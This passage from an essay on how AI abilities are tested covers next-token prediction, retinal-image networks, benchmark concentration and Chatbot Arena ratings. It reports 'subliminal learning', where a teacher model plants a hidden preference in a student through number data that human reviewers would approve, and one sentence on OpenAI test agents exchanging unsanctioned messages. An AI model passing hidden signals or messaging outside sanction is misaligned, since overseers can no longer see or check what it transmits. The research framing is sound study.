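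These tests still rely on behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in output as the most important check on their diagrams, and He and colleagues judge a circuit by the network's output. Asking Haiku for a sum and asking again after changing one feature are different experiments, so this reliance isn't circular. But a researcher who distrusts all behavioural evidence would also have to distrust most of what we know about circuits.

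Mechanisms that fit human concepts are also easier to find with these methods than mechanisms that don't, even if the model uses both. Researchers name the features themselves, and the J-space consists of patterns tied to single words or word fragments. It never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity. Swapping number words mostly failed, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or represents them in a form that their method can't read.

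## Abilities that people lack or cannot judge

Behavioural testers can also overlook abilities that people have no name for, because they have to think of a question before they can ask it. Turing's game began with an interrogator trying to tell a man from a woman by asking typed questions. A neural network can tell men from women very well using photographs of the inside of the eye, but no interrogator would have thought to ask a witness to try this.

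People can often check an answer they couldn't have produced. Anyone with access to a patient's records can see whether the network was right about the patient's sex. An ability is harder to test if people can't recognise a good answer either, or if nobody realises there is anything to test.

### Guessing the next piece of a text

Developers first train an LLM to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) measured how well people do the same task. They built a website where players guessed each token in a passage of web text, seeing the right answer before guessing the next. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses, 29 per cent of them correct. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was right 56 per cent of the time. Even GPT-Neo-125M, more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, beat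 every player.

Practice made little difference. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

The game was a little unfair to people, who had not studied how the models divide text into tokens. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models narrowed considerably. They could not tell whether it narrowed because the other tokens had confused people or because the filter had also removed rare names, which LLMs know well.

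A single best guess also ignores the probabilities that an LLM gives to all the other tokens. The usual measure of such predictions is perplexity:

$$P = 2^{L}$$

Here L is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the token that actually came next. A lower perplexity is better. If the right token always gets a probability of 1/8, then L is 3 and the perplexity is 8, the same as for someone guessing among eight equally likely tokens.

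Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for every token they predict, so in a second game 54 people compared two tokens at a time. One was the real next token and the other came from GPT-2, an older and smaller model. The players rated how likely each was to be the real one, and the researchers used the ratios between these ratings to calculate the probability a player gave the real token. For example, if there are only two alternatives, and a player thinks one is half as likely as the real token and the other a quarter as likely, she gives the real token a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57 per cent. People again did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2. This may be partly because people are bad at stating probabilities, and some players found the scoring hard to understand.

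GPT-2 scores above people on these prediction tests even though people write much more coherently, because a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. A tester who only read essays would rank GPT-2 below a person and miss its advantage at prediction.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that language models may predict text better than people because they store more general knowledge, and that a good predictor may still be bad at planning. Stored knowledge probably explains much of the gap, but a very large memory for text is itself an ability people lack. The models are old, but this matters less than usual because even the smallest beat everyone.

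### Signals in pictures that people don't see

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The photographs came from 284,335 patients, whose records included facts such as age, sex, smoking and blood pressure. The researchers then tested the networks on about 13,000 other patients.

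They scored sex by a measure called AUC, which was 0.97. This means that if someone picks a man and a woman at random, the network rates the man's photograph as the more likely to be male 97 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 0.5, and the score for smoking was 0.71. For quantities such as age, they compared the average error with the error from always guessing the average patient:

| Quantity | Network's average error | Error from guessing the average |
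|---|---|---|
| Age, British volunteers | 3.26 years | 7.06 years |
| Age, US clinic patients | 3.42 years | 8.48 years |
| Systolic blood pressure | 11.35 mmHg | 14.57 mmHg |
| Body mass index | 3.29 | 3.62 |

The network is very good at reading sex and age, fair at blood pressure and hardly better than guessing at body mass index.

The table has no human baseline. Poplin and colleagues used the average patient instead, because no one had established how well these facts could be read from the retina. They say experts had not previously thought such facts were present or measurable in these photographs. That suggests eye doctors couldn't see them, but a test would be stronger evidence. Doctors had little reason to try, since they can ask patients their age, and some might learn to see these facts with enough feedback.

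A network can also score well by using a chance pattern in the data, such as one clinic using a particular camera mostly for men. This is unlikely to explain the result for sex, because the network predicted it equally well for British volunteers photographed with one type of camera and for mainly Hispanic US patients photographed with several. To see which parts of the picture mattered, the researchers made heat maps with a smaller network, and eye doctors examined them without knowing what each network was predicting. The maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and those for age highlighted the blood vessels, but they did not show the doctors which features of these areas to look for.

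In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so slightly that people saw no change but a classifier mistook, say, a dog for a cat. They labelled each picture with the classifier's mistake, so that every label looked wrong to people, and trained a new classifier only on these pictures. The new classifier still did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The invisible alterations must have contained patterns that distinguish cats in ordinary photographs too, and the new classifier had learned to use them.

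### A preference passed on through numbers

People can also overlook an effect of one model on another. Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning" in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper the following year. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the procedure with models that anyone can download:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love some animal.
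2. The teacher continues thousands of number sequences, such as 145, 267, 389.
3. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and the marks between them.
4. A "student" model trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without seeing the instruction about the animal.
5. The researchers ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

When the animal was a wolf, the result depended on the opening instruction that the student model received in both training and testing. With the standard instruction, which identified the model as Qwen, the share of its answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9 per cent to as much as 50.4 per cent. With an instruction that identified it as ChatGPT, the share reached 97.9 per cent. Someone who read the training data would see only numbers and have no obvious reason to think of wolves.

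This is more a side effect of training than an ability, since neither model's task involved passing on a preference. It belongs in this section because a human reviewer would approve the data, and the effect appears only when someone trains a student model on that data and asks it about animals.

Cloud and colleagues had a mathematical reason to expect the effect when teacher and student start as the same model. Suppose that learning to love wolves changed the teacher's internal numbers, or weights, by a small amount d. For a given prompt, let g describe how much the output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g·d. Training the student to close this gap moves its weights by a small multiple of (g·d)g. To find how far this step goes in the teacher's direction, we multiply it by d:

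$$\big((g \cdot d)\,g\big) \cdot d = (g \cdot d)^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so copying the teacher on any prompt, even one about numbers, moves the student towards the teacher, or at least no further away. If the student started from different weights, it would have a different g, and the step could move it towards the teacher or away. Cloud and colleagues also found no transfer between models that started independently, which suggested a shared start might be necessary.

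It is not. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the starting weights, the training text and its order, and the design of the model. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model with no special preference. The middle column below gives the share of students that favoured the animal more than every control did. The last column gives the typical gain among those students only, in percentage points.

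| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same start, different order of text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different start and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different start and text | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia with OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

All these effects occurred too often to be chance, so preferences can pass between unrelated models. But most of the gains are small unless the teacher and student are the same model, which fits the mathematical argument fairly well. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that the gains differ because the internal change that produces the preference has parts specific to one model, which have less effect on another.

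Preferences passed between different models more easily when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token instead of from finished number sequences. Training on these probabilities transferred preferences in 26 of 30 such pairs. However, the probabilities included those for animal names, and transfer was much weaker in tests that removed them, so part of the signal was not hidden.

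Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues found it with full training too, but in a much smaller model and with a high learning rate. Both results can be right, and if they are, the effect is not always an artefact of LoRA.

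The signal may also be simpler than it seems. Tang and colleagues replaced each number with a random one, keeping only how often the teacher began its replies with each number. This removed any information in the order of the numbers, but Pythia students still showed 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect, and OLMo students 5 to 36 per cent. In Pythia, at least, a statistician could notice something unusual by counting the numbers, but couldn't tell from the counts alone that the cause involved elephants.

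### Habits that appear in groups

An interrogator who questions one agent at a time may also miss what many agents do together. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of an LLM play a naming game. In each game, two copies picked at random each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see its last five games but was not told that it belonged to a group. The whole group agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds with three of the four models tested, and took longer with the oldest, Llama 2.

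Groups of people also reach agreement in similar experiments, so this isn't an ability that people lack. It doesn't take much intelligence either, because a simple mathematical model with fixed rules follows nearly the same course. Surprisingly, some letters won more often than others, even when single copies of the AI had no preference.

The researchers traced this in a version with only the letters Q and M. With no earlier games to consider, Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, a copy chose M 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, so that it had played Q against M and then M against Q, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. An agent that treated the letters alike would have produced the same percentage in both cases. The asymmetry grew as the copies met one another, and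 M became the more likely winner.

A tester could therefore find the bias in a single copy of the agent by giving it the right history of two games, but she would have to know which history to try.

Baumann and Starnini (2026) show in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* that a tester can learn a lot from single agents if she chooses the conditions well. They simulated networks of 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of their contacts had shared it. They also tested a single agent, with 200 queries for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of contacts who had shared it. The agent shared a post at most 1 per cent of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but 20 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post, when the same fraction, 20 of 100, had.

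Predictions of how far posts would spread matched the full simulations only when they took the number of contacts into account. Those predictions also matched the points at which a post suddenly reached most of the network. These agents had no memory and made only yes-or-no choices, so the spread was easier to predict than it would be among agents that hold long conversations. But the result counts against the idea that a group must have some ability that no test of its members could reveal.

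In the naming game, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used a rival letter, to see how many it took to change the group's choice. In an experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent of the group. With LLMs, it ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. The researchers call for tests of the collective bias with people, and human groups may show something similar.

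Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suspect that the models were reproducing training text about such games. They showed the rules to 14 LLMs, and most identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the right strategy. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that knowing the game isn't enough for an agent to work out which letter to choose. They also found that every model they asked answered that it was playing a single opponent.

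Barrie and Törnberg's explanation accounts quite well for the agreement, which was the less surprising result, but poorly for the preference for M over Q, which the literature on such games gives no reason to expect.

Other group effects are more harmful. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) lists earlier experiments in which debate between LLMs made answers more factual, but also others in which agents abandoned correct answers to agree with the rest. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI test agents had exchanged unsanctioned messages in July.

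### Grading answers without a human judge

In many benchmarks, people supply the right answers, which limits what a high score can mean. *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (Hernández-Orallo, 2020) gives the example of CIFAR10, a set of pictures labelled by people. A machine can beat the average person on it only because the average person sometimes disagrees with those labels. Scores without a ceiling can also be uninformative. One program scored 999,990 points at Pac-Man, while the best human score was 266,330. The game's designers chose the points arbitrarily, so scoring almost four times as high doesn't make the program four times as good at anything in particular.

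Hernández-Orallo divides the work of a test into producing a task, solving it and verifying the solution. Any of these can be the hardest. A person can multiply 83 by 97 and ask a machine which two primes multiply to 8,051. With much larger primes, no person could find the answer by hand, but anyone with a calculator could check it. The first row of the table shows this example, and the other rows adapt cases that Hernández-Orallo discusses.

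| Task | Producing it | Solving it | Verifying the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the two primes behind a large number | Easy | Hard | Easy |
| Get a robot out of a difficult maze | Hard | Hard | Easy |
| Translate a poem | Easy, from existing poems | Hard | Hard |
| Continue a newly written poem | Hard | Hard | Hard |

People can test some abilities far beyond their own, as long as they can produce the tasks and verify the answers. They can do this for factoring and mazes, but not for translating poems, because a reader without enough skill can't tell a brilliant translation from a merely fluent one.

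Testers can sometimes check an answer against what happens, even when no expert could verify it. For example, a common way to score a rain forecast is to square the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. A system that gives a 90 per cent chance of rain gets a penalty of 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it doesn't. Over many days, the system with the lower average penalty is the better forecaster, whether or not any meteorologist understands its method.

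Checking predictions against outcomes works less well when the outcomes are slow or rare. Poplin and colleagues also trained a network to predict which patients would have a major heart problem, such as a heart attack, within five years. Only 150 patients in the test group had one. The network's AUC was 0.70 and a standard medical risk calculator's was 0.72, but both figures were too uncertain to show which method was better. Outcomes also can't be used to test a skill when nobody records them, and a forecast that people act on can change the outcome it predicts.

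Mathematical proofs can be checked without waiting. In the computer language Lean, a program can check every step of a proof against the rules of logic. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. The news site The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

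A checker of this kind verifies only the statement it receives. Suppose someone wants a proof that there are infinitely many primes, stated as "for every number n there is a prime larger than n". If the statement leaves out "larger than n", the number 2 is enough to prove it, and Lean will accept the proof. A person still has to read the statement, although that is usually much less work than reading the proof. Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is interesting, and most abilities don't produce proofs.

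When a question has no proof or known outcome yet, a tester can check whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) did this for chess, forecasting and legal decisions in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that some sports records would get worse over time, although a record can only stay the same or improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to his record.

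A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, even when nobody knows the right one. It doesn't show which answer is wrong, and a model that never contradicts itself may still be bad at the task. A forecaster who gives rain a 50 per cent chance every day also gives no rain a 50 per cent chance, so her forecasts are consistent but useless. Fluri and colleagues' check relies on rules that people can interpret, so it can also miss abilities whose answers follow no rule that people know.

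Hernández-Orallo would replace the human judge with a machine. In one version, the machine looks for problems that the system has about an even chance of solving, because problems that are much too easy or too hard reveal little. A machine judge isn't limited by human patience and skill, but it also needs testing. In the transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games, LLM judges fell for many of the same personas that fooled people. If an LLM grades another LLM on a task that no person can check, the two may share a mistake, as LLMs often do on multiple-choice questions.

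### Looking for abilities that nobody has named

All four groups found their results because they had thought of something to measure. Poplin and colleagues could discover that the retina shows a person's sex because the records included it. If the retina also shows something that hospitals don't record, their method would have missed it.

A tester doesn't always need a hypothesis about what to look for. She could train a network to predict every entry in a hospital's records from every kind of picture it stores, and see which predictions succeed. But if she tries 1,000 entries that have nothing to do with the pictures and accepts any result that chance would produce only 5 per cent of the time, she will find about 50 false signals. She has to test the successful predictions again on new patients before believing them.

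She could also look for differences first and name them later. Hernández-Orallo suggests measuring how similarly systems behave and building a taxonomy from the results. A program can learn to tell two models apart without anyone specifying what distinguishes them, as the detectors did with people and LLMs. A person then has to work out which difference the program used. It may be only a habit of punctuation, or it may be an ability that one model has and the other lacks.

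Even a test for one specific trait should measure other traits too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tracked preferences for 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colours at once. When a teacher model had one preference, the student model's liking for related traits often increased more than its liking for the teacher's trait. A tester who asked only about the teacher's trait would have underestimated the effect or missed it.

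When a search finds nothing, its value depends on how likely it was to succeed if there was something to find. Suppose that before the search we think there is a probability q that a model has some ability, and that the search would detect it with probability s if it did. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability after it fails is

$$\frac{q(1-s)}{q(1-s) + (1-q)}$$

If q is 20 per cent and the search would detect the ability 80 per cent of the time, a failure to find it lowers the probability that the ability exists to about 5 per cent. If the search would detect it only 10 per cent of the time, the probability falls to about 18 per cent, so the failure is almost no evidence that the ability is absent.

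Experiments on subliminal learning include several failures of the second kind. With the downloadable model they tested, Cloud and colleagues found that preferences for only four animals passed to the student. They had used one size of LoRA add-on, and when Nief and colleagues tried larger ones, a preference for eagles also passed strongly. The opening instruction mattered too. Students trained with the standard instruction but tested without it mentioned wolves in at most about 13 per cent of their answers. Tang and colleagues add that a model may be bad at passing a preference to a copy of itself but good at passing it to another model. A tester who tried only one animal, setting or partner model could easily have concluded that the effect did not exist.

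For an ability that nobody has named, neither q nor s has an obvious value. Testers can estimate s for some abilities by training a model to do something unusual, hiding this from a second team, and measuring how often that team finds it. The estimate applies only to abilities like the ones they train in, which people also have to think of first. The method can therefore show that a search is bad, but not that it would find everything.

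One could object that an ability with no effect on people or the world doesn't need a test, and that if an ability does have an effect, someone will eventually notice and can investigate the cause without having named the ability in advance. This is reasonable for anyone with a limited budget, since watching for unexplained outcomes is probably a better use of time than trying to imagine every strange thing a machine might do.

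However, the reply is weaker than it sounds, because an effect can exist long before anyone traces it to its cause. Clinics removed patients' names from the US retinal photographs before sharing them with Poplin and colleagues. Nobody knew then that a trained network could read a patient's sex and approximate age from the photographs, but anyone who trained one could already have learned both. A preference for wolves that passes between models through numbers could likewise spread through several generations before anyone happened to ask about it.

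The reply also answers which tests are worth running, but not what kind of intelligence a system has, if "kind" means its full profile. GPT-2's skill at predicting text was part of its profile before anyone compared it with people's skill, and would have been even if nobody had found a use for it.

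## How evaluations decide which abilities get attention

Testers can miss an ability because nobody has thought of it or because everyone has agreed to measure something else. Machine-learning researchers usually demonstrate progress by raising a score on a benchmark, so they get little credit for an ability that no popular benchmark measures. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists the parts of a typical benchmark: a problem to learn, a dataset divided into training and evaluation examples, a measure such as accuracy, and a public leaderboard. Somebody has to choose each part, and many other researchers then spend years working on the benchmark.

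### Many papers, few datasets

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured how much researchers concentrate on the same datasets. They took 26,691 papers from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning papers, and sorted them into 133 tasks, such as face recognition and image generation. They then counted how often papers on each task used each dataset.

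To summarise the counts, they used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|}{2n\sum_{j} x_j}$$

Here n is the number of datasets that papers on the task use, and x is the number of times they use a particular one. The researchers multiply the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. A score of 0 means papers use all the datasets equally, and a score of 1 means they all use the same one.

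Suppose a task has four datasets, and papers use one of them seven times and the other three once each. The popular dataset's count differs from each of the others by 6, and the double sum includes each of those three pairs twice, giving 36. G is then 36 / (2 × 4 × 10), or 0.45, which the correction raises to 0.60. The median across tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. For comparison, the Gini coefficient for income in South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's figures, is 0.63.

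A task's size and age might affect its concentration score regardless of any trend, so Koch and colleagues adjusted for both. Their model still predicted a rise of 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The trend was weaker in language tasks, where even its direction depended on the details of the statistical model. The evidence for growing concentration therefore comes mainly from other areas, and it covers only the years before LLMs took over most of the field.

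Researchers also borrowed datasets designed for other tasks. Only 7.49 per cent of the papers on image generation used a dataset made for image generation. Researchers borrowed even though people were making suitable datasets. In the median task, 62.5 per cent of the different datasets in use were made for that task, but researchers used them less often than the borrowed ones.

Just twelve institutions introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded dataset uses. Corporations, the US military or the Chinese government exclusively funded four of the eight leading face recognition datasets.

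Other counts also show that a few datasets get most of the attention. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), the most popular 5 per cent of vision datasets appear in as many papers as the remaining 95 per cent. *DataFinder* (2023) reports that nearly half of its robotics papers used KITTI, a dataset recorded from a car. This seems a narrow basis for a whole field, because a robot that folds laundry needs abilities that a car doesn't.

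Some concentration is useful, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge. Two methods are easy to compare only if someone has tried both on the same data, and few institutions can afford to collect medical records or film thousands of hours of driving. A high Gini coefficient doesn't show that researchers are neglecting abilities, because a few popular datasets might cover more abilities than many obscure ones. The researchers counted datasets, not abilities, and they say their study could not show whether powerful institutions steer research through the datasets they publish.

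According to *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), the share of papers about datasets and benchmarks has since risen, from about 10 per cent in 2022 to 18 per cent in 2025, although the 2025 figures are incomplete. This may widen the range of abilities that researchers test, but in the earlier data they were already creating many datasets that few others used.

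### From reading faces to counting words

Benchmarks had less influence in the early decades of AI than they do now. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces how that changed, using 45 interviews, archives and a count of published papers. For about thirty years, the US defence research agency DARPA gave a few leading laboratories large grants with little supervision. Its managers often couldn't assess the work themselves. According to one official history, they judged progress partly by how nervous speakers were at meetings.

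In 1985 a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, proposed a competition in speech recognition. Each team would run its program on recordings the team had not heard before, and the team whose program transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant. All teams would have to share their methods.

The first contest, in 1987, was between a Carnegie Mellon University program that used hand-written rules and a program from the company BBN that used statistics. The statistical program won narrowly, then won clearly the following year against more teams. Linguists had dismissed statistical programs as "dumb engineering". The score was crude because it ignored whether a word mattered to the meaning of the sentence, but it settled a dispute that had lasted for years.

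The method spread to other areas, and researchers gradually stopped reporting some kinds of evidence. Papers in the 1990s often included a learning curve, a graph of a program's accuracy against the number of examples it had trained on. Later papers mostly replaced it with a table of final accuracies. Suppose one program reaches 90 per cent after a thousand examples and another reaches 92 per cent after a million. The table would rank the second program higher, even though a learning curve would show that the first learns far more efficiently. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, so by his definition the field stopped reporting the most relevant evidence.

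In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition competition by a wide margin. Its design was nearly identical to a 1989 network's, but graphics cards made it possible to train a much larger version. Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences, published between 1993 and 2018, for keywords belonging to five approaches to AI. Papers on deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, surged in 2013. The number of papers on the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of a fast-growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson call this dominance of one approach a monoculture.

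### Whether benchmarks caused the narrowing

The paper counts show that the field narrowed after benchmarks had become dominant, but not that benchmarks caused this. The counts begin in 1993, six years after the first contest, so they include no period without benchmarks for comparison.

Koch and Peterson's history also suggests that benchmarks alone weren't enough to create the monoculture. For about 25 years researchers competed on benchmarks and still pursued several approaches, including decision trees and support vector machines. Koch and Peterson think this variety lasted partly because computers were too slow for any approach to pull far ahead, and partly because reviewers still cared about theory. The monoculture came only after graphics cards, very large datasets and a few rich technology companies had arrived. Koch and Peterson present benchmarks as one cause alongside these.

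Alternatively, deep learning may have taken over because it worked better. If so, many other ways of judging progress would also have favoured it, though perhaps more slowly. Benchmarks have twice helped unpopular approaches, first the statistical programs of 1987 and then deep learning. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a lot of stigma around deep learning and says that without ImageNet and similar benchmarks, it might have taken many more years to be accepted.

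The remaining argument, about incentives, is fairly good. If a paper needs a record score to be published, the safest plan is to slightly improve the method that holds the record. An anonymous scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power at least guarantees some improvement, whereas nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough. Once one approach has won, this incentive would slow the development of others, even if benchmarks helped the winning approach to win. Comparing research communities that adopted benchmarks at different times would test the argument better than studying the history of a single field.

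Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, are more concerned with the ideas that disappear. They borrow the term "exaptation" from biology, where it means that a trait that evolved for one purpose becomes useful for another. For example, some jaw bones in the ancestors of mammals became part of the ear. Similarly, graphics cards were developed for video games and later became useful for AI. An idea can be reused like this only if somebody keeps working on it while it looks uncompetitive, and Lotfi and colleagues argue that judging everything by benchmarks makes people less likely to do so.

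They give several examples from AI. Neural networks lost ground to support vector machines around 2000 because support vector machines did better on the benchmarks of the time. Neural translation programs existed by 1997 but didn't displace statistical ones until the 2010s. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes pictures and another learns to tell them from real ones, didn't claim to beat existing methods. One reviewer thought the paper might not be strong enough for the conference.

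But all of these ideas eventually succeeded, and the conference accepted the 2014 paper. The examples therefore show that benchmarks may delay good ideas, not that they stop them from succeeding. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the innovations that never happened. They compare the situation to conservation, where we protect many species because we can't tell which will prove essential. The comparison supports keeping some variety, but we can't use it to decide how much, and funding an unpromising idea leaves less money for others.

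One of their proposals would especially help research on unfamiliar abilities. A conference could rank the same papers separately by benchmark results and by novelty, and accept the best from each list. Someone who discovers an ability that no benchmark measures can't report a record score for it, so their paper looks weak in a single ranking but might come first in the novelty ranking.

### Who decides what counts as a task

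A benchmark with many contributors should be less narrow than one from a single laboratory. The Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark (BIG-bench), which appeared in 2022, has 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions. Its organisers wanted tasks they believed language models could not yet do. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* mentions guessing a film from a row of emojis and playing a role in a mock trial. People also attempted the tasks and could search the internet as they worked. No model of the time beat the best person on any task, although the best model beat the average person on some.

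In *Human Tests for Machine Models*, Kohavi and Weichselbraun (2025) studied how the contributors made their tasks. They used methods from ethnography and linguistic anthropology to analyse the project's GitHub repository. They conclude that contributors relied on lay ideas about language, thought and intelligence, and made implicit judgements about what makes a test meaningful. Common beliefs about language thus helped to determine what the benchmark measures, and Kohavi and Weichselbraun think these beliefs also influence how developers imagine future models.

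Their method is good for finding assumptions that contributors never stated, but it can't show whether the tasks work. Someone with a naive theory of humour could still write a good test of whether a model understands jokes. The bigger problem is the tasks that nobody proposed. BIG-bench went beyond the imitation game by not requiring a machine to pass as a person, but somebody still had to think of each task and consider it a reasonable test of intelligence. A group of 450 contributors will think of far more tasks than one person would, but they are unlikely to think of predicting a person's sex from an image of the retina.

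People also run tests for different purposes. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 125 papers in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* and found six largely separate traditions of testing. One group may use "capability evaluations" to mean checking whether a model is safe to release, while another means finding out whether it can do a particular job in a company. The ability to break into a computer network would make a model fail the safety check but impress a security firm. Each group can run its tests well and still ignore what the other wants to know.

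### What a benchmark's name promises

A benchmark may measure something other than the ability it names. Psychologists call a test valid if it measures what it is supposed to. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed the validity of 445 LLM benchmarks with the help of 29 experts. They found widespread weaknesses in how benchmark developers define abilities, choose questions and report results. Only about 16 per cent of the benchmark papers used statistical tests to compare models.

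This last omission can create progress that didn't happen. Suppose that an old model answers 80 per cent of 200 questions correctly and a new one answers 84 per cent. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{200} + \frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{200}} \approx 0.038$$

or 3.8 percentage points. A gap of 4 points is about what we would often see between two equally good models, yet the new one would take first place on a leaderboard.

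Vague definitions do more lasting damage. If a "reasoning" benchmark can be solved mostly from memory, a developer who adds more facts to the training data will get a higher score, believe the model reasons better, and see less need to work on reasoning itself. ADeLe's ratings of what each question demands could expose the mistake.

Tests of human-likeness also have a problem with their answer keys. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) describes a study in which people answered questions from ten existing benchmarks. The study found significant flaws in the tasks and in the supposedly correct answers, which benchmark designers often hadn't checked with people. The paper also criticises designers for ignoring disagreement among people. If 55 per cent of people think a character in a story is jealous and 45 per cent don't, but the key lists only the majority's answer,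 a machine that always answers "jealous" will get full marks. It would then count as human-like even though its answers vary less than people's do. This objection doesn't apply to arithmetic, where the right answer doesn't depend on how many people give it.

### Turning votes into a ranking

Chatbot Arena doesn't use an answer key. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the website in 2023. A visitor types any question, reads replies from two unnamed models, and votes for the better reply.

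To turn millions of such votes into a ranking, the Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also apply to sports and chess. Every model gets a rating R, and the probability that voters prefer model A to model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The ratings are the numbers that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. If A has a rating of 1,300 and B has 1,200, the exponent is −0.25 and A should win 64 per cent of the time. A 20-point lead means a win rate of only 53 per cent. Two models can therefore be several places apart on the leaderboard even though voters prefer the higher-ranked one only slightly more than half the time.

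The formula assigns each model a single number, so it hides how the model's abilities vary by subject. Suppose A wins 90 per cent of votes on programming questions and B wins 90 per cent on poetry. If visitors ask about each equally often, both models win half the votes and get the same rating. If three quarters of the questions are about programming, A wins 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent, which gives it a lead of about 147 points. As with Legg and Hutter's measure, the ranking depends on the weights, which here depend on who visits a website. The Arena does publish separate rankings for some kinds of question, which makes this easier to notice.

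Voters also respond to how an answer looks. In August 2024 the Arena's researchers extended the formula to include differences in length and formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type. In simplified form, the new formula adds the advantage from style to the difference in ratings. If A and B are equally good but A's style gives it a 50-point advantage, A will win 57 per cent of the votes.

Length mattered most. When the researchers adjusted for style, small models such as GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The adjustment can go too far, since longer answers sometimes win by containing more useful information. The researchers had only votes, so they could not fully separate the effect of length from that of content. To do so, they would need to show people the same content at different lengths, or different content at the same length.

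### Choosing the version that voters like

A company that knows how voters behave can adapt its models to them. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues reported that some companies privately tested many unreleased models on the Arena and could choose which one to publish. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Lotfi and colleagues cite this work as evidence that undisclosed testing helps a handful of companies and distorts a ranking that influences what researchers work on.

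Part of the advantage can come from luck. Suppose that 27 versions are equally good and that each measured rating has a typical random error of 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average, while the rating of a company that tests only one version will have no upward bias.

The Arena replied that it publishes a rating only for the model a company releases, so a company can't just pick its best test result to report. It also objected to treating all the versions as equally good, which it compared to crediting luck for the record of the best shooter in a basketball league. It added that any company could submit more models for testing.

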